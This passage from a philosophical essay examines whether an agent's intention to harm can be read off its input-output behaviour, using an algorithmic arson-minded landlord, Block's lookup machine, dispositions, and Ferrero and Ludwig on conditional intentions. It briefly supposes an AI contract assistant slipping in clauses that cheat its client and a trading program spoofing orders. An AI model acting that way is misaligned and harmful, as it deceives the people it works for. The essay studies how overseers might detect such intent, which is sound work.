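They measure control as log₂(p(α | e) / p(α)), where α is the action and e is an event. Suppose a woman walking to work carries straight on with probability 0.8, but only 0.4 when there is a $20 note on the ground. If she sees a note and carries on, the result is log₂(0.4 / 0.8), or −1 bit. The negative sign means that the note made her action less likely, perhaps because she was sticking to her goal. Complexity can be illustrated by a lamp with a switch at each end of the stairs. The position of one switch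 gives no information about whether the lamp is on, but the two positions together determine it.

Pandžić and colleagues stress that no single feature is enough to infer intention. For example, someone who chooses actions by throwing a die would score high on conflict. They expect agents that plan with a model of the world to score highest on the other four features, but they haven't tested this yet.

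Their measures provide evidence that an agent has *some* aim, but they don't identify which one. If we swapped "burn" and "extinguish" throughout the record, every score would stay the same, because the formulas use only probabilities. An arsonist and a firefighter could therefore have identical scores. The landlord would also look like a simple reflex whatever it wanted, because its action depends entirely on the payout. Its conflict score is zero, and we can predict what it will do from a single event.

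Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, are more directly concerned with ability. They propose that evaluators score an AI system from 0 to 4 on each of five dimensions:

- purpose: whether it keeps to a goal when someone tries to divert it
- foresight: whether it anticipates the consequences of its actions
- volition: whether it starts subtasks without a prompt
- temporal commitment: whether it returns to a plan after an interruption
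- coherence: whether its actions fit together and match its explanations

The evaluators then average the scores and assign a level from 0 (an average below 1) to 4 (an average of at least 3.6). In a hypothetical example, an assistant that drafts and revises contracts for a lawyer averages about 3.0, which puts it at level 3. Chiappetta and Mahari suggest that the lawyer should then have to approve the contracts' key clauses.

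Chiappetta and Mahari speak of "intentional capacity", and their score mostly measures capacity. An assistant that writes fair contracts and one that slips in clauses to cheat its client could both average 3.0. Because the score is an average, a system that scored 0 for foresight and 4 on every other dimension would get 3.2 and reach level 3, although it anticipated nothing. Chiappetta and Mahari want to know how closely people should supervise a system, and its abilities may be a good guide to that. Their proposal still needs validation, and even a validated score wouldn't show that a system intended a particular harm.

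### A machine that looks everything up

Could a system behave in every situation as if it had an intention, and still not have one? Block asks a similar question about intelligence in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. He considers the view that intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone types, and describes a machine that has this capacity but, he thinks, no intelligence.

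A person can type only a finite number of different strings of sentences in an hour. Block imagines a large team of programmers who list every such string that reads as a conversation in which one party replies sensibly. When a user types sentence A, a machine searches this list for strings that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the user then types C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. It can continue for the whole hour, but Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the only intelligence it displays is that of its programmers.

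Block argues that programmers could in principle build a robot in the same way, by listing what it should do after every sequence of sights and sounds. Suppose they list what an arsonist would do. If someone hides the matches, the robot looks for a lighter because a programmer included that response in the list. The robot would pass the blocked-route test and any test of robustness, even though it never weighs a fire against anything else.

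It isn't clear that anyone else has the intention either. The wit in the machine's jokes belongs to whoever wrote them, but the programmers might have filled in the arsonist's table without wanting to burn anything, just as a novelist can work out what a poisoner would do at every turn without wanting to poison anyone.

Nobody could build such a table in practice. Block considers a rough estimate of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings for an hour's conversation, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because his opponents are making a claim about what intelligence *is*. *Behaviorism and psychologism* raises a different objection, that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. If so, a behaviourist could agree with Block that the machine lacks intelligence without looking inside it.

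Davis asks why such a table would exist. We can imagine a scrambled egg putting itself back together, but we know we will never see it happen, so we should be careful about what we conclude from imagining it. A table that matched a conscious mind by chance would be a similar miracle. Davis makes this point about consciousness, but the same reasoning applies to intent. If a robot behaved exactly like an arsonist, we should look for an explanation, and an intention to burn something would be an obvious candidate.

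That is sensible advice about evidence, but it doesn't make behaviour sufficient for intention. To explain the table, we would have to ask who made it and why, which means looking for intent in the causes of the behaviour. Davis also accepts that different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, as when an actor plays a character whose state of mind he doesn't share. If intent is a cause of behaviour, it matters which mechanism produced the behaviour.

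### Which computation is inside?

Looking inside a system helps only if there is a fact about which computation it carries out. Hilary Putnam and Searle both argued that it is too easy for a system to count as carrying out a computation. Putnam's method, in *Representation and Reality* (1988), works for almost any object that keeps changing, such as a rock warming in the sun. We can label the rock's exact physical state at noon "reading the offer", its state a minute later "comparing it with 20", and its state a minute after that "refraining". Under these labels, the rock has gone through the landlord's steps in the right order. Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of its moving molecules had the same structure as the program.

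In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), David Chalmers replied that this labelling covers only what happened, not what *would* have happened with another input. Block made a similar point about the bucket of water. With an offer of 25, the landlord would have gone on to burn the building, but the labelling doesn't make the corresponding claim true of the rock.

But Putnam also argued that any object that does have the right inputs and outputs would count as running every program with those inputs and outputs, so functionalism would collapse into behaviourism. This would be a problem for Version 3, because a landlord that weighs the payout against the tenant's life and one that looks the payout up in a table would be running the same programs, as long as they set the same fires.

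To avoid this, Chalmers required each part of a program's state to correspond to a separate part of the machine. He also required the machine's parts to affect one another as the program specifies, including in situations that never arise.

An engineer can tell the two landlords apart by looking inside them. In the one that deliberates, one part holds the payout and another holds the −20. If the engineer changes the −20 to 0, that landlord will set a fire for a payout of 10. The landlord with the table has no such part, so the engineer would have to rewrite the table's entries. The engineer can also test what the −20 represents. If it goes to 0 when the landlord learns that the tenant has moved out, but doesn't change when the cost of clearing the site falls, it probably represents the tenant's death.

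Even someone who doesn't care about imaginary tables has a reason to look inside the system. Suppose the insurer has never offered more than 15, and the landlord has always refrained. "It would never endanger its tenant" fits this record just as well as "It would accept the tenant's death for more than 20." Rohin Shah raised this kind of problem for AI systems in a comment on jbkjr's post, arguing that the intentional stance may have predicted a system's behaviour well so far, but we need another reason, such as knowledge of the system's mechanism, to expect it to keep working in new situations. jbkjr agreed, and added that a model of a system's aims should generalise better if it mirrors the processes that produce the behaviour. We could offer the landlord 25 and see what it does, but that might kill the tenant. An engineer who finds the −20 and knows how the landlord uses it can work out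 whether it would accept without making the offer.

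## The objection that capacity is mistaken for intention

Suppose the engineer finds the −20 and works out that the landlord would burn its building for a payout of 25. She now knows what the landlord would do, but it doesn't follow that the landlord intends to do it. This is the most natural objection to the output definition. Against Version 1, the argument goes as follows:

1. On Version 1, any agent with some input that yields a harmful act intends that harm.
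2. Almost every capable agent has such an input.
3. Most of these agents do not intend the harm.
4. So Version 1 is false.

The argument is valid, and its premises are stronger than it needs. One agent that would do the harm on some input but doesn't intend it is enough to refute Version 1. The words "almost every" and "most" make it harder for a defender to dismiss such counterexamples as rare exceptions.

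Premise 1 just restates Version 1. If a defender says she is using "intends" in a technical sense that covers any harm an agent would do on some input, then she is no longer telling us what intentions are, and we couldn't use her results to decide whether someone meant to do harm.

A nurse who has never hurt anyone illustrates premise 2. If a colleague handed her a syringe of poison labelled as saline, she would inject it. Almost anyone could be tricked into a fatal mistake, and a bad enough threat would sway many people who saw through the trick. The exceptions are mostly agents with no means of doing the harm, such as a pocket calculator. The nurse is useful to the hospital because she acts on information from labels and colleagues, which also makes it possible for someone to use her to kill.

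That leaves premise 3. It seems obvious that the nurse doesn't intend to kill her patients, but a defender of Version 1 has a reply.

### Intentions people don't know they have

The manager who rejects female applicants may have an aim he would sincerely deny. Perhaps the nurse and the rest of us also unknowingly intend to kill.

But the manager's aim affects what he does now, leading him to throw away women's CVs every week. The nurse's readiness to trust a label doesn't lead her to look for poison or to arrange to be alone with a patient. If she found out about the trick in time, she would be relieved. A functional account therefore gives us little reason to credit her with an intention that has none of the usual effects.

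Version 1 would also give people far too many intentions. If it is right about harms, it should also be right about rescues. The nurse would save the same patient's life on other inputs, so she would intend both to kill him and to save him. People do sometimes have conflicting intentions, but once they notice the conflict, they have a reason to give one up. The nurse has no such reason, because she can consistently remain disposed to respond differently to different labels.

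A defender might say instead that everyone is disposed to murder and that conscience keeps the disposition from showing. Handfield and Bird discuss a similar claim about following rules in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*. Someone who means addition by "plus" still gets some sums wrong, and a few philosophers have suggested that she is really disposed to add correctly but that other dispositions interfere. Handfield and Bird object that at least some of the interfering dispositions are relatively permanent parts of her, so we can't say that they merely hide a straightforward disposition to add correctly. By the same reasoning, a lifelong conscience is part of what determines how a person is disposed to act, so it doesn't conceal a disposition to murder.

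Clarke, Ashwell and several others reject the principle behind this objection. They think a thing can have a disposition that its own make-up would always prevent it from showing. If they are right, some peaceful people may be disposed to murder after all, but we would still need an argument that these people intend to murder.

Some people are probably just waiting for a chance to do harm. A clerk who has decided to empty the till the first time his boss forgets to lock it seems to intend the theft already, and Version 1 correctly implies that he does. His case is compatible with Premise 3, which is only that *most* agents who would do a harm on some input don't intend it.

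### Which inputs count?

Version 2 tries to avoid the objection by counting only relevant inputs, which should at least exclude the agent's own decisions. A surgeon would kill her patient if she decided to, but this shows only that she is able to. Vetter and Jaster describe a man so afraid of spiders that he can't even try to touch one, although he would touch one if he tried. If trying counted as an input, a woman who could never bring herself to hurt anyone might count as intending to hurt someone just because she is physically able to.

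Even if we exclude the agent's decisions from the inputs, requiring harm on only some input implies that nearly everyone intends harm, since the nurse's mislabelled syringe isn't a decision of hers. If we instead require harm on *every* relevant input, and R is at all wide, almost no one intends harm. An arsonist who means to burn a warehouse tonight would go home if she saw a child at the window. Contract law faces a similar problem. Courts can treat a promise as fraudulent if the promisor didn't intend to keep it, but, as Klass points out in *A Conditional Intent to Perform*, nobody intends to keep a promise in all circumstances.

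Gillessen's *Reasoning with Unconditional Intention* raises the same worry about someone who intends to go to the theatre. Surely she doesn't intend to go if an earthquake is about to devastate the city. Cases like this have led Luca Ferrero and others to think rational intentions must have conditions built into them.

Gillessen disagrees in *Flat intentions – crazy dispositions?* (2017). He argues that someone who intends to go to the theatre is disposed to go even when going would be crazy. But this disposition is *pro tanto*, meaning other dispositions can outweigh it. If she habitually reconsiders her plans when something important changes, she will stay at home during an earthquake.

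This is another reason to reject "every input", because she can unconditionally intend to go and still not go on some inputs. But it doesn't support "some input". Gillessen argues that people who have intentions have certain dispositions, whereas the output definition requires the converse, that people with certain dispositions have intentions. The nurse could be disposed to folly in all sorts of ways without intending any of it.

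Perhaps an agent intends a harm if it would do the harm on *most normal* inputs. Manley and Wasserman defend a similar account of dispositions in *On linking dispositions and conditionals* (2008). They say an object is disposed to do M in circumstances C if and only if it would do M in a suitable proportion of the possible cases of C, where each case specifies everything that could affect the result. A glass can survive a lucky fall and still be fragile, because it would break in enough other falls.

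It is hard to say what proportion of cases this is because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) explains, there are infinitely many cases, and most of the sets we would like to compare are the same size. For example, there are as many possible payouts to the landlord between 0 and 20 as there are above 20. If we consider only payouts from 0 to 25 and weight them evenly, the landlord burns the building in 20% of cases, but if we go up to 100, it does so in 80%.

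The scale matters as well as the range. For payouts from 1 to 1,000, the landlord burns the building in about 98% of cases if every unit counts equally, but in about 57% on a logarithmic scale, which gives equal weight to 1–10, 10–100 and 100–1,000. Using the offers that the insurer actually tends to make would avoid the choice of scale, but the insurer could then give the landlord an intention to burn the building just by becoming more generous to its customers in general, before the landlord had heard about the change.

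The word "normal" is also a problem. Some philosophers say that a glass is fragile if it would break when struck under standard conditions. Cheng objects, in *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions*, that we can't tell whether a glass meets this definition unless the conditions are specified, and that specifying them seems to require the idea of fragility to decide which conditions to leave out. The same problem arises with the mislabelled syringe. The natural reason for calling it abnormal is that the nurse would kill with it without intending to, but we can't use that reason in a definition of intention.

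We might leave out inputs that can't occur. Suppose the insurer's form has no room for a number above 15. Vetter and Jaster discuss a principle of Michael Fara's that would make this matter. According to Fara, a rubber ball nailed to a wall has no disposition to bounce when dropped, because nobody can drop it. Randolph Clarke replied that this makes too many dispositions depend on an object's surroundings. Salt in an unbreakable container still seems to be soluble. Similarly, the landlord would still trade its tenant's life for 25, even if the insurer's form has no room for that number. If this trade-off worries us, the form's limit is no reason to ignore it.

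### One letter in a thousand

Even if we agreed how to measure proportions, they wouldn't tell us what an agent intends. Suppose an insurer sends one of 1,000 equally likely letters to the landlord and to a human caretaker of an identical building. In 999 of the letters, the insurer offers 5. In the other, it offers 25, and a criminal has added a note saying he will kill the caretaker's daughter unless the building burns down.

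The landlord still values its tenant's death at −20. The caretaker wouldn't receive any of the insurance money. She values her tenant's death at −1,000 and her daughter's at −2,000, and she believes the threat.

| Letter | Landlord burns | Landlord refrains | Caretaker burns | Caretaker refrains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the 999 | −15 | 0 | −1,000 | 0 |
| The last one | 5 | 0 | −1,000 | −2,000 |

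Both burn their buildings in response to the same one letter in a thousand. They compute the same function from letters to acts, so Versions 1 and 2 must classify them the same way, whatever R is. A rule about proportions doesn't help, since the proportion is 0.1% for each, and would be 50% for each if the insurer sent that letter half the time.

But suppose the landlord has already decided to burn its building as soon as it gets a good offer, and checks the post every morning hoping for one. The caretaker has never imagined such a threat. Before any letter arrives, the landlord intends arson and the caretaker doesn't. If they could choose which letter to receive, the landlord would choose the last one, because the landlord would gain 5, and the caretaker would choose any of the others.

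Whittle (2010), in *Dispositional Abilities*, extends the distinction between general and specific abilities to dispositions, and calls the two kinds global and local. She imagines that she could reliably jump over a five-foot bar in one lucky set of circumstances but would fail in almost all others. She would then have a local ability to clear the bar but not the global one. Similarly, a sturdy brick with one weak spot isn't fragile, although it would shatter if something hit it there.

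The landlord and the caretaker are like this brick. Each has a local disposition to burn the building on reading the last letter but no global disposition to burn it. So Whittle's distinction explains why it sounds wrong to call the caretaker "disposed to commit arson", but not how her state of mind differs from the landlord's. Someone can also intend an act that few inputs would trigger. A sniper waiting for one particular face among a thousand passers-by will shoot on only one input in a thousand, but he certainly intends to kill.

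### Doing harm without intending it

Version 3 also requires the agent to select the act because it would bring about the harm. This handles some, but not all, of the ways an agent can do harm on some input without intending to.

| How the harm comes about | Example | Does Version 3 exclude it? |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | The nurse trusts the label | Yes |
| Coercion | The caretaker burns the building to save her daughter | No |
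| Malfunction | A fault makes the landlord start a fire | Only if the fault comes after the decision |
| Unnerving wish | A climber's wish to drop his partner makes him lose his grip | Only if we can say what "selects" means |

The nurse is the easy case because she thinks she is giving saline and wouldn't go ahead if she knew what was in the syringe.

Coercion is a harder case. When the caretaker reads the note, she learns that destroying the building would save her daughter, so she starts the fire. On Version 3, she intends the loss of the building but not her tenant's death, which is a reason against starting the fire. That seems right once she has read the note, because she burns the building on purpose, even though the threat excuses her.

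But if R includes the last letter, Version 3 also implies that she intended to destroy the building on every ordinary morning before the letter arrived. So the capacity objection applies to Version 3 as well. Version 3 describes how an agent that intends a harm would choose the act, but it still counts choices the agent hasn't made and may never have to make.

With malfunctions, it matters where the fault is. A computer might store a payout of 5 as 00000101. If a stray particle flips the digit worth 16, the stored number becomes 21, and the landlord burns the building because it wrongly calculates a profit of 1. Its belief about the payout is false, but it still chooses to destroy the building in order to collect. Under Version 3, the loss of the building is therefore intended, which seems correct here.

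Suppose instead that the landlord decides to refrain, but a fault in the wiring lights the fire anyway. The landlord hasn't selected the fire, so Version 3 excludes this case. Whether Versions 1 and 2 exclude it depends on what we mean by f. If f is the function the program specifies, f(5) is still "refrain" and the fire isn't the landlord's output, but if f is whatever the hardware does, f(5) is "burn".

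The climber example comes from Davidson's essay *Freedom to Act*. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. This want and belief unnerve him so much that his grip loosens and the other man falls. He never chose to let go and didn't do so intentionally.

Davidson's early account of acting with an intention required a desire and a belief, and the climber has both. The desire and belief cause his hand to open, but in the wrong way. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

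If "selects it for that reason" in Version 3 means only that the representation of the harm causes the act, Version 3 wrongly implies that the climber intended to drop his partner. Requiring that the agent would have acted differently without the wish doesn't exclude the climber, because without the wish he would have stayed calm and held on. It would be better to require that the wish cause the act through a decision. This excludes the climber, but Version 3 then relies on an account of deciding that it doesn't provide. Davidson doubted that anyone could spell out the right way for attitudes to cause an action.

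Deviance can also come after the act. Suppose a gunman shoots at his rival and misses, but the noise starts an avalanche that buries the rival. We might hesitate to say that the gunman killed his rival intentionally. But the gunman clearly intended to kill him, so this kind of deviance is less of a problem for a definition of what an agent intends.

### Finks, masks and mimics

The same difficulty arises for dispositions. Philosophers once hoped to define them with simple conditionals, so that a glass would be fragile if and only if it would break if struck. Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine all held such views. The counterexamples to these definitions fall into three groups, and similar cases arise for intention.

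| | An object | A person |
|---|---|---|
| Fink | A wire is live, but a safety device would cut the power as soon as anyone touched it | A man intends to shoot his brother on sight, but the sight of him would melt his anger |
| Mask | A glass is fragile, but its packing would stop it breaking if someone struck it | A woman intends to burn a barn when the farmer leaves, but a guard would stop her |
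| Mimic | A styrofoam dish isn't fragile, but a man who hates the noise it makes when struck would tear it apart | The climber doesn't intend to drop his partner, but his nerves would make him do it |

A fink removes a disposition when its trigger occurs, while a mask leaves the disposition in place but blocks its effect. In both cases, the disposition or intention exists even though the conditional is false. With a mimic, the conditional is true but there is no such disposition or intention.

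In *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), David Lewis considers an objection to finks based on timing. If the wire stays live for a moment after someone touches it, it would seem to conduct during that moment. If it goes dead at once, the safety device has to act instantaneously, as causes normally don't. The objection has less force against the case of the man who intends to shoot his brother, because he takes a few seconds to raise the gun and his anger can fade in that time.

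Finks can also work the other way round. Suppose a wire is dead, but a device would make it live as soon as anyone touched it. If we touched the wire to test it, we would get a shock, but we would be wrong to conclude that it had been live all along.

A landlord that has never considered an offer above 20 is in a similar position. If the insurer offers it 25, the landlord calculates that a fire would be worth 5 and decides to burn the building. We wanted the offer to show whether the landlord had the intention, but the offer may have created it. So "it would burn the building for 25" can be true of a landlord that doesn't yet intend to burn anything.

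Lewis proposed a better analysis of dispositions. Simplified, his analysis is that an object is disposed to respond to a trigger if it has some intrinsic property that would, together with the trigger, cause the response if the trigger came and the object kept the property for long enough. An intrinsic property is a property of the object itself and not of its surroundings. The live wire with the safety device passes this test because it would conduct if it stayed as it is. If we use the same test for intention, the angry brother also passes.

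Even the landlord that has never considered a high offer is disposed to burn the building for 25. Its values are intrinsic to it, and if it kept them and received that offer, the values and the offer would together cause a fire. But this is a disposition to form an intention and then carry it out, which someone can have without having the intention. For example, a woman might say yes if an old friend proposed to her, but if the idea has never crossed her mind, she doesn't intend to marry him. A better theory of dispositions therefore won't answer the capacity objection on its own.

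Lewis's analysis still has trouble with masks and mimics. The packed glass would keep its structure when struck and yet not break. Choi and Gundersen defend the simple conditional by making the trigger more specific. They say the packed glass is disposed to break when struck *without the packing*, not simply when struck. We could likewise say that the woman would burn the barn if the farmer left and no guard was there. But rain or a flat tyre might also stop her. If we cover all such obstacles with "unless something keeps her from carrying out her intention", we are again using intention to define intention.

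Lewis treats mimics differently. He suggests that when we call a thing fragile, we mean that it would break through a certain direct and standard process, which excludes the case of the man who tears up the styrofoam. This is much like requiring the climber's wish to cause his act in the right way. To apply Lewis's approach to intentions, we would need to know what the standard process is for them.

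Chance causes a further problem. In *Minkish dispositions*, Alan Hájek argues that a thing can have a disposition even though it *might* not show it when triggered. Intentions are often like this. Someone who intends to jump from the high diving board might lose his nerve at the top, so it may not be true that he *would* jump. If an intention required a guaranteed output, people would have very few intentions. We could ask instead how likely the agent is to act, but agents with different intentions can have the same probabilities, as in the case of the landlord and the caretaker.

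### Intending what one can't do

Capacity isn't necessary for intention either. Suppose a woman stabs her uncle in his bed, not knowing that he died an hour earlier. She intends to kill him, but no input could now lead her to cause his death, so all three versions wrongly imply that she lacks that intention.

Under the Criminal Attempts Act 1981, a person in England can be guilty of attempting an offence even if the facts make it impossible, and a court judges the intention by the facts as the person believed them to be. A man can therefore be guilty of an attempt if he tries to blow up a shop with explosives that he believes are real but that are fakes sold to him by undercover police. Under Version 1, he does intend the explosion, but for a bad reason. He would have caused one if the police had sold him real explosives, and that is also true of a film technician who was expecting fakes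 and didn't intend an explosion.

An algorithm can still intend harm after it loses the ability to cause it, though someone trying to make it safe might conclude otherwise. Suppose she cuts the wire between the landlord and its igniter without telling the landlord. At a payout of 100, the landlord still decides to burn the building, sends the command and expects a fire. Cutting the wire protects the tenant, which may matter more than anything else, but it doesn't change what the landlord intends. If a colleague repairs the wire before the landlord sends its next command, the building will burn.

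The landlord may no longer have the intention after learning that the wire is cut. Plausibly, nobody can intend to do what they are certain they can't do. A person who knows that she can't fly may wish to fly, but she can't settle on doing it. So what an agent intends depends on what it believes it can do, and its actual ability affects its intentions only by affecting those beliefs.

Sometimes removing the ability to do wrong would also remove the ability to do something useful. For example, a trader is "spoofing" if she places an order she intends to cancel before anyone accepts it, usually to give a false impression of supply or demand. The United States outlawed this in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. An honest trading program must also be able to place and cancel orders, so an engineer can't prevent spoofing by removing that ability.

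How often a program cancels orders doesn't settle whether it is spoofing either. A program that is able to spoof might cancel almost all its orders without spoofing, because it placed each one intending to trade and then prices moved. Another with the same ability might cancel no more often than the average trader but spoof by placing a few large orders only to mislead.

We can amend the output definition to require only that the agent *expect* its act to cause the harm on some input. The woman with the knife then counts as intending to kill her uncle, and the landlord with the cut wire counts as intending to burn the building. The nurse with the mislabelled syringe no longer counts as intending to kill her patient, because she expects the injection to be harmless.

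The amendment doesn't fix the caretaker case. If she received the threat, she would start the fire and fully expect it to destroy the building. So she still counts today as intending to destroy the building, even though nobody has threatened her and she is sweeping the stairs.

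## Conditional intentions and acts one merely would do

"If the payout passes 20, the landlord will burn the building" is true of a landlord that has already decided to do so. "If anyone threatens her daughter, the caretaker will burn the building" is true of the caretaker, even though she has no such plan. The landlord's condition is part of what it intends, while the caretaker's is a condition under which she would form the intention.

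### Two readings of "if"

In *Conditional Intentions*, Ferrero (2009) takes his examples from Mozart's opera *Don Giovanni*, in which Don Giovanni comes across a statue of the Commendatore, a man he has killed. The sentence "If Don Giovanni invites the statue to dinner, the statue will dine with him" has two readings. On the external reading, the statue does not yet intend to dine with him, and the speaker predicts that an invitation would lead it to form that intention. On the internal reading, the statue already intends to dine with Don Giovanni if he asks. It would learn from an invitation that the time had come, but it wouldn't gain a new aim.

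People's remarks about themselves can be ambiguous in the same way. A man who says "If my brother-in-law brings up politics, I'll leave" may be announcing a plan, or he may be warning his host because he knows his own temper.

Ferrero also mentions a logical difference between the readings. On the external reading, if Don Giovanni invites the statue, it will intend to dine, so if it doesn't intend to dine, he hasn't invited it. This inference fails on the internal reading, because the statue may intend to dine if he invites it, and he may have invited it without the statue hearing him.

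The output definition does not distinguish the two readings. The harm here is Don Giovanni's descent into hell, which ends the dinner in the opera. On either reading, the statue goes to dinner when invited, and Versions 1 and 2 depend on nothing else. Version 3 also requires the statue to go because of what will happen to Don Giovanni, but a statue that decided only on hearing the invitation could go for that reason too.

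Conditions inside an intention can also play different roles. Donna Elvira, whom Don Giovanni has abandoned, sings that she will tear out his heart if she finds him and he doesn't return to her. Finding him is an enabling condition, because she can't kill him otherwise. His failure to return is what Ferrero calls a restrictive condition, because she could kill him anyway but has chosen to give him a chance. If she went into seclusion to avoid finding him, she would be giving up her intention. But she can beg him to come back and still intend to kill him if he refuses. For the landlord, having matches is an enabling condition and a payout above 20 is a restrictive one.

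### Two landlords, one function

Suppose two landlords would each burn their building only if offered a payout above 20. The first worked this out last winter, decided to burn the building if such an offer came, and has checked the offers every day since. The second has never seen an offer above 15 or considered what to do with one. If an offer of 25 arrived, the second landlord would work this out for the first time and set the fire.

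The payout today is 5. "It will burn the building if the payout passes 20" is true of the resolved landlord on the internal reading, but it is true of the other landlord only on the external reading. According to Ferrero, a conditional intention is in force from the moment the agent forms it. The agent has to take whatever steps she thinks necessary to be ready, and her other plans have to be compatible with it. So the two landlords may respond quite differently to news that has nothing to do with today's payout:

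| News | Resolved landlord | Other landlord |
|---|---|---|
| The petrol station will close for a month | Buys petrol now | Does nothing |
| The council wants to install sprinklers | Objects | Agrees |
| The insurer will announce new rates at noon | Waits for the announcement | Carries on as usual |

Ferrero contrasts this with a conditional apology. If Don Giovanni tells Elvira, "If I have hurt your feelings, I apologize," and he hasn't hurt them, he has not apologised. The apology takes effect only if the condition holds, whereas the resolved landlord's intention provides a reason to buy petrol even if a good offer never comes.

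A defender of the output definition could reply that buying petrol is also an output, so the landlords compute different functions. That is true if the function covers everything they do. But the definition covers only the harmful output, which they share, and leaves out the other outputs, such as buying petrol, that show the intention.

Some conditional intentions don't show in behaviour before the condition is met. Ferrero gives the example of someone who buys a lottery ticket and commits to a plan for the jackpot, although there may be nothing to do about the plan before the draw. He calls such intentions "practically idle". If the resolved landlord already has petrol in the basement and its offers arrive automatically, it may behave exactly as the other landlord does. An engineer might still find a stored decision in the resolved landlord's memory, or discover that it would replace the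 petrol if somebody took it.

An agent can calculate what to do under some condition without yet deciding to do it. Donna Anna might conclude, "If Don Giovanni killed my father, I'll kill him," and then decide to sleep on it. Ferrero says she has suspended her deliberation and doesn't yet have the conditional intention. A landlord could likewise calculate that a fire would be worth 5 at a payout of 25 without having decided to set one. In a program that always acts on its calculations, though, there may be no difference between calculating and deciding.

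### Contingency plans

Kirk Ludwig explains the difference between the landlords in another way. According to Ferrero's summary in *Ludwig on Conditional Actions*, Ludwig thinks a conditional intention is a commitment to a contingency plan for what to do on learning that some condition obtains. The condition must matter to the agent's decision, she must not yet know whether it obtains, and she must be able to find out in time without too much trouble. Ludwig adds that if she could control the condition, she must have sufficient reason not to.

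For example, someone may intend to run for office if the incumbent doesn't. She doesn't register or raise money yet, but she watches what the incumbent does. The resolved landlord watches the offers in much the same way. The other landlord has no contingency plan and so, on Ludwig's account, no conditional intention.

Ludwig and Ferrero disagree about what happens when the agent learns that the condition has been met. Suppose an offer of 100 arrives on Monday and the resolved landlord can't use its petrol until Wednesday. Ludwig thinks its conditional intention is replaced by a new, unconditional intention to burn the building. Ferrero thinks it keeps the same intention and the payout moves into the background of its planning.

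If the insurer withdraws the offer on Tuesday, we would expect the landlord to go back to waiting. Ferrero can explain this easily, because on his view the landlord never stopped intending to burn the building *if* the payout was above 20. Ludwig, in *Reply to Ferrero*, instead explains it by saying that the landlord's underlying motivation stays the same. By this he means what the landlord would want, all things considered, in each way the world might turn out.

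Ludwig's explanation also suggests that the output definition describes something like motivation instead of intention. Both landlords have the same motivation in his sense, because each would, all things considered, want to burn the building in a world with a payout of 25, even if it had never thought about such a world. Ludwig thinks an intention is a commitment that an agent forms based on that motivation.

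Ludwig also argues that Ferrero includes too much in the content of intentions. Suppose Ludwig intends to retire next year because he will have enough money. On New Year's Eve a financial crisis wipes out his savings, and he retires the next day without knowing this. He surely retires intentionally, but if he intended to retire *with enough money*, he didn't do what he intended. In another example, he puts strawberry gelato in his trolley because it is on his list, having forgotten that he listed it because his dinner guests love it. He still knows what he intends to buy.

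Ferrero objects in turn that an intention can have a condition that isn't a reason for the act. We understand someone who says he'll leave a party in Chicago if the temperature in Jakarta is 76.5°F. Ludwig agrees that someone could have this intention, though he thinks it would be irrational unless it served some larger plan, such as making a point. An odd condition is therefore weak evidence against an intention. If a landlord burned its building only when the payout was exactly 37, the explanation might be a bug or a bet it had made.

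The retirement and gelato cases seem to be a problem for Ferrero mainly when the agent takes a condition for granted. They are less of a problem when the agent is still waiting to see what happens, as the resolved landlord is. On either account, the resolved landlord has a conditional intention to burn its building if the payout is 5, and the other landlord does not.

### Not just making a conditional true

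Intending to do A if C is different from intending to make the conditional "if C, then A" true. In elementary logic, that conditional is true whenever C is false or A is true. If the landlord intended to make the conditional true, it could carry out its intention by persuading the insurer to keep the payout low. It would also be carrying out its intention today without doing anything, since the payout is only 5.

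Ferrero discusses a nurse who intends to change a patient's dressing tomorrow if he is still alive. If her aim were only to make the conditional true, she could do so by killing him. Ferrero doesn't think this example is conclusive, because the nurse's duties might explain why killing him would be unacceptable. His main argument is that carrying out an intention is an achievement. If the patient dies in the night, the nurse hasn't carried out her intention. It has become moot, meaning that nothing would any longer count as carrying it out.

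Ferrero also argues from an intention that the agent turns out to be unable to carry out. Suppose the resolved landlord discovers that it can't burn the building, because someone has rebuilt it in concrete. The landlord can now make "if the payout passes 20, the building burns" true only by keeping the payout from passing 20. On the view Ferrero rejects, it should therefore lobby the insurer for lower payouts. The much more natural conclusion is that it should drop its plan.

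In *Conditional Promises and Conditional Intentions*, Wilfrid Sellars tries to answer a related objection that the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda raised against him. In logic, "if C, then A" is equivalent to "if not A, then not C". So if intentions follow the same logic as their contents, a man who intends to visit a friend if he finishes his essay also intends not to finish his essay if he doesn't visit his friend. That sounds wrong, because he means the visit to depend on finishing the essay, not the other way round.

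Ludwig allows that a conditional intention is satisfied, in a limiting sense, when its condition fails, but he agrees with Ferrero that this is different from carrying it out. The landlord aims to burn the building at a payout above 20, and does not achieve that aim if the payout never exceeds 20.

### Is every intention conditional?

Jacquette (2003), in *Conditional Intent in the Strange Case of Murder by Logic*, suggests that much, if not most, intending is conditional. For example, a man who intends to spend his holidays in Europe intends to go if he can afford it, the political situation allows it and he can find a hotel. We usually leave such conditions unstated.

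According to Ferrero, most of an intention's conditions belong to its "deep structure", which the agent may never have spelled out. In Mozart's *Don Giovanni*, Elvira would take Don Giovanni back, but perhaps not if he turned out to be a serial killer, even if this possibility has never crossed her mind. His servant Leporello declares that he must leave his master forever, whatever the consequences, but then agrees to stay for four gold pieces.

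This might seem to help the output definition. If every intention is conditional, the landlord's readiness to burn its building at 25 looks less like a special case. And if an intention can include conditions its owner has never considered, perhaps a landlord that has never considered a high offer also has an intention it doesn't know about.

But even if every intention has conditions, not everything an agent would do under some condition is an intention. Elvira is already settled on killing Don Giovanni, and her unconsidered conditions limit that commitment. The second landlord isn't settled on burning anything, so there is nothing for the payout to limit.

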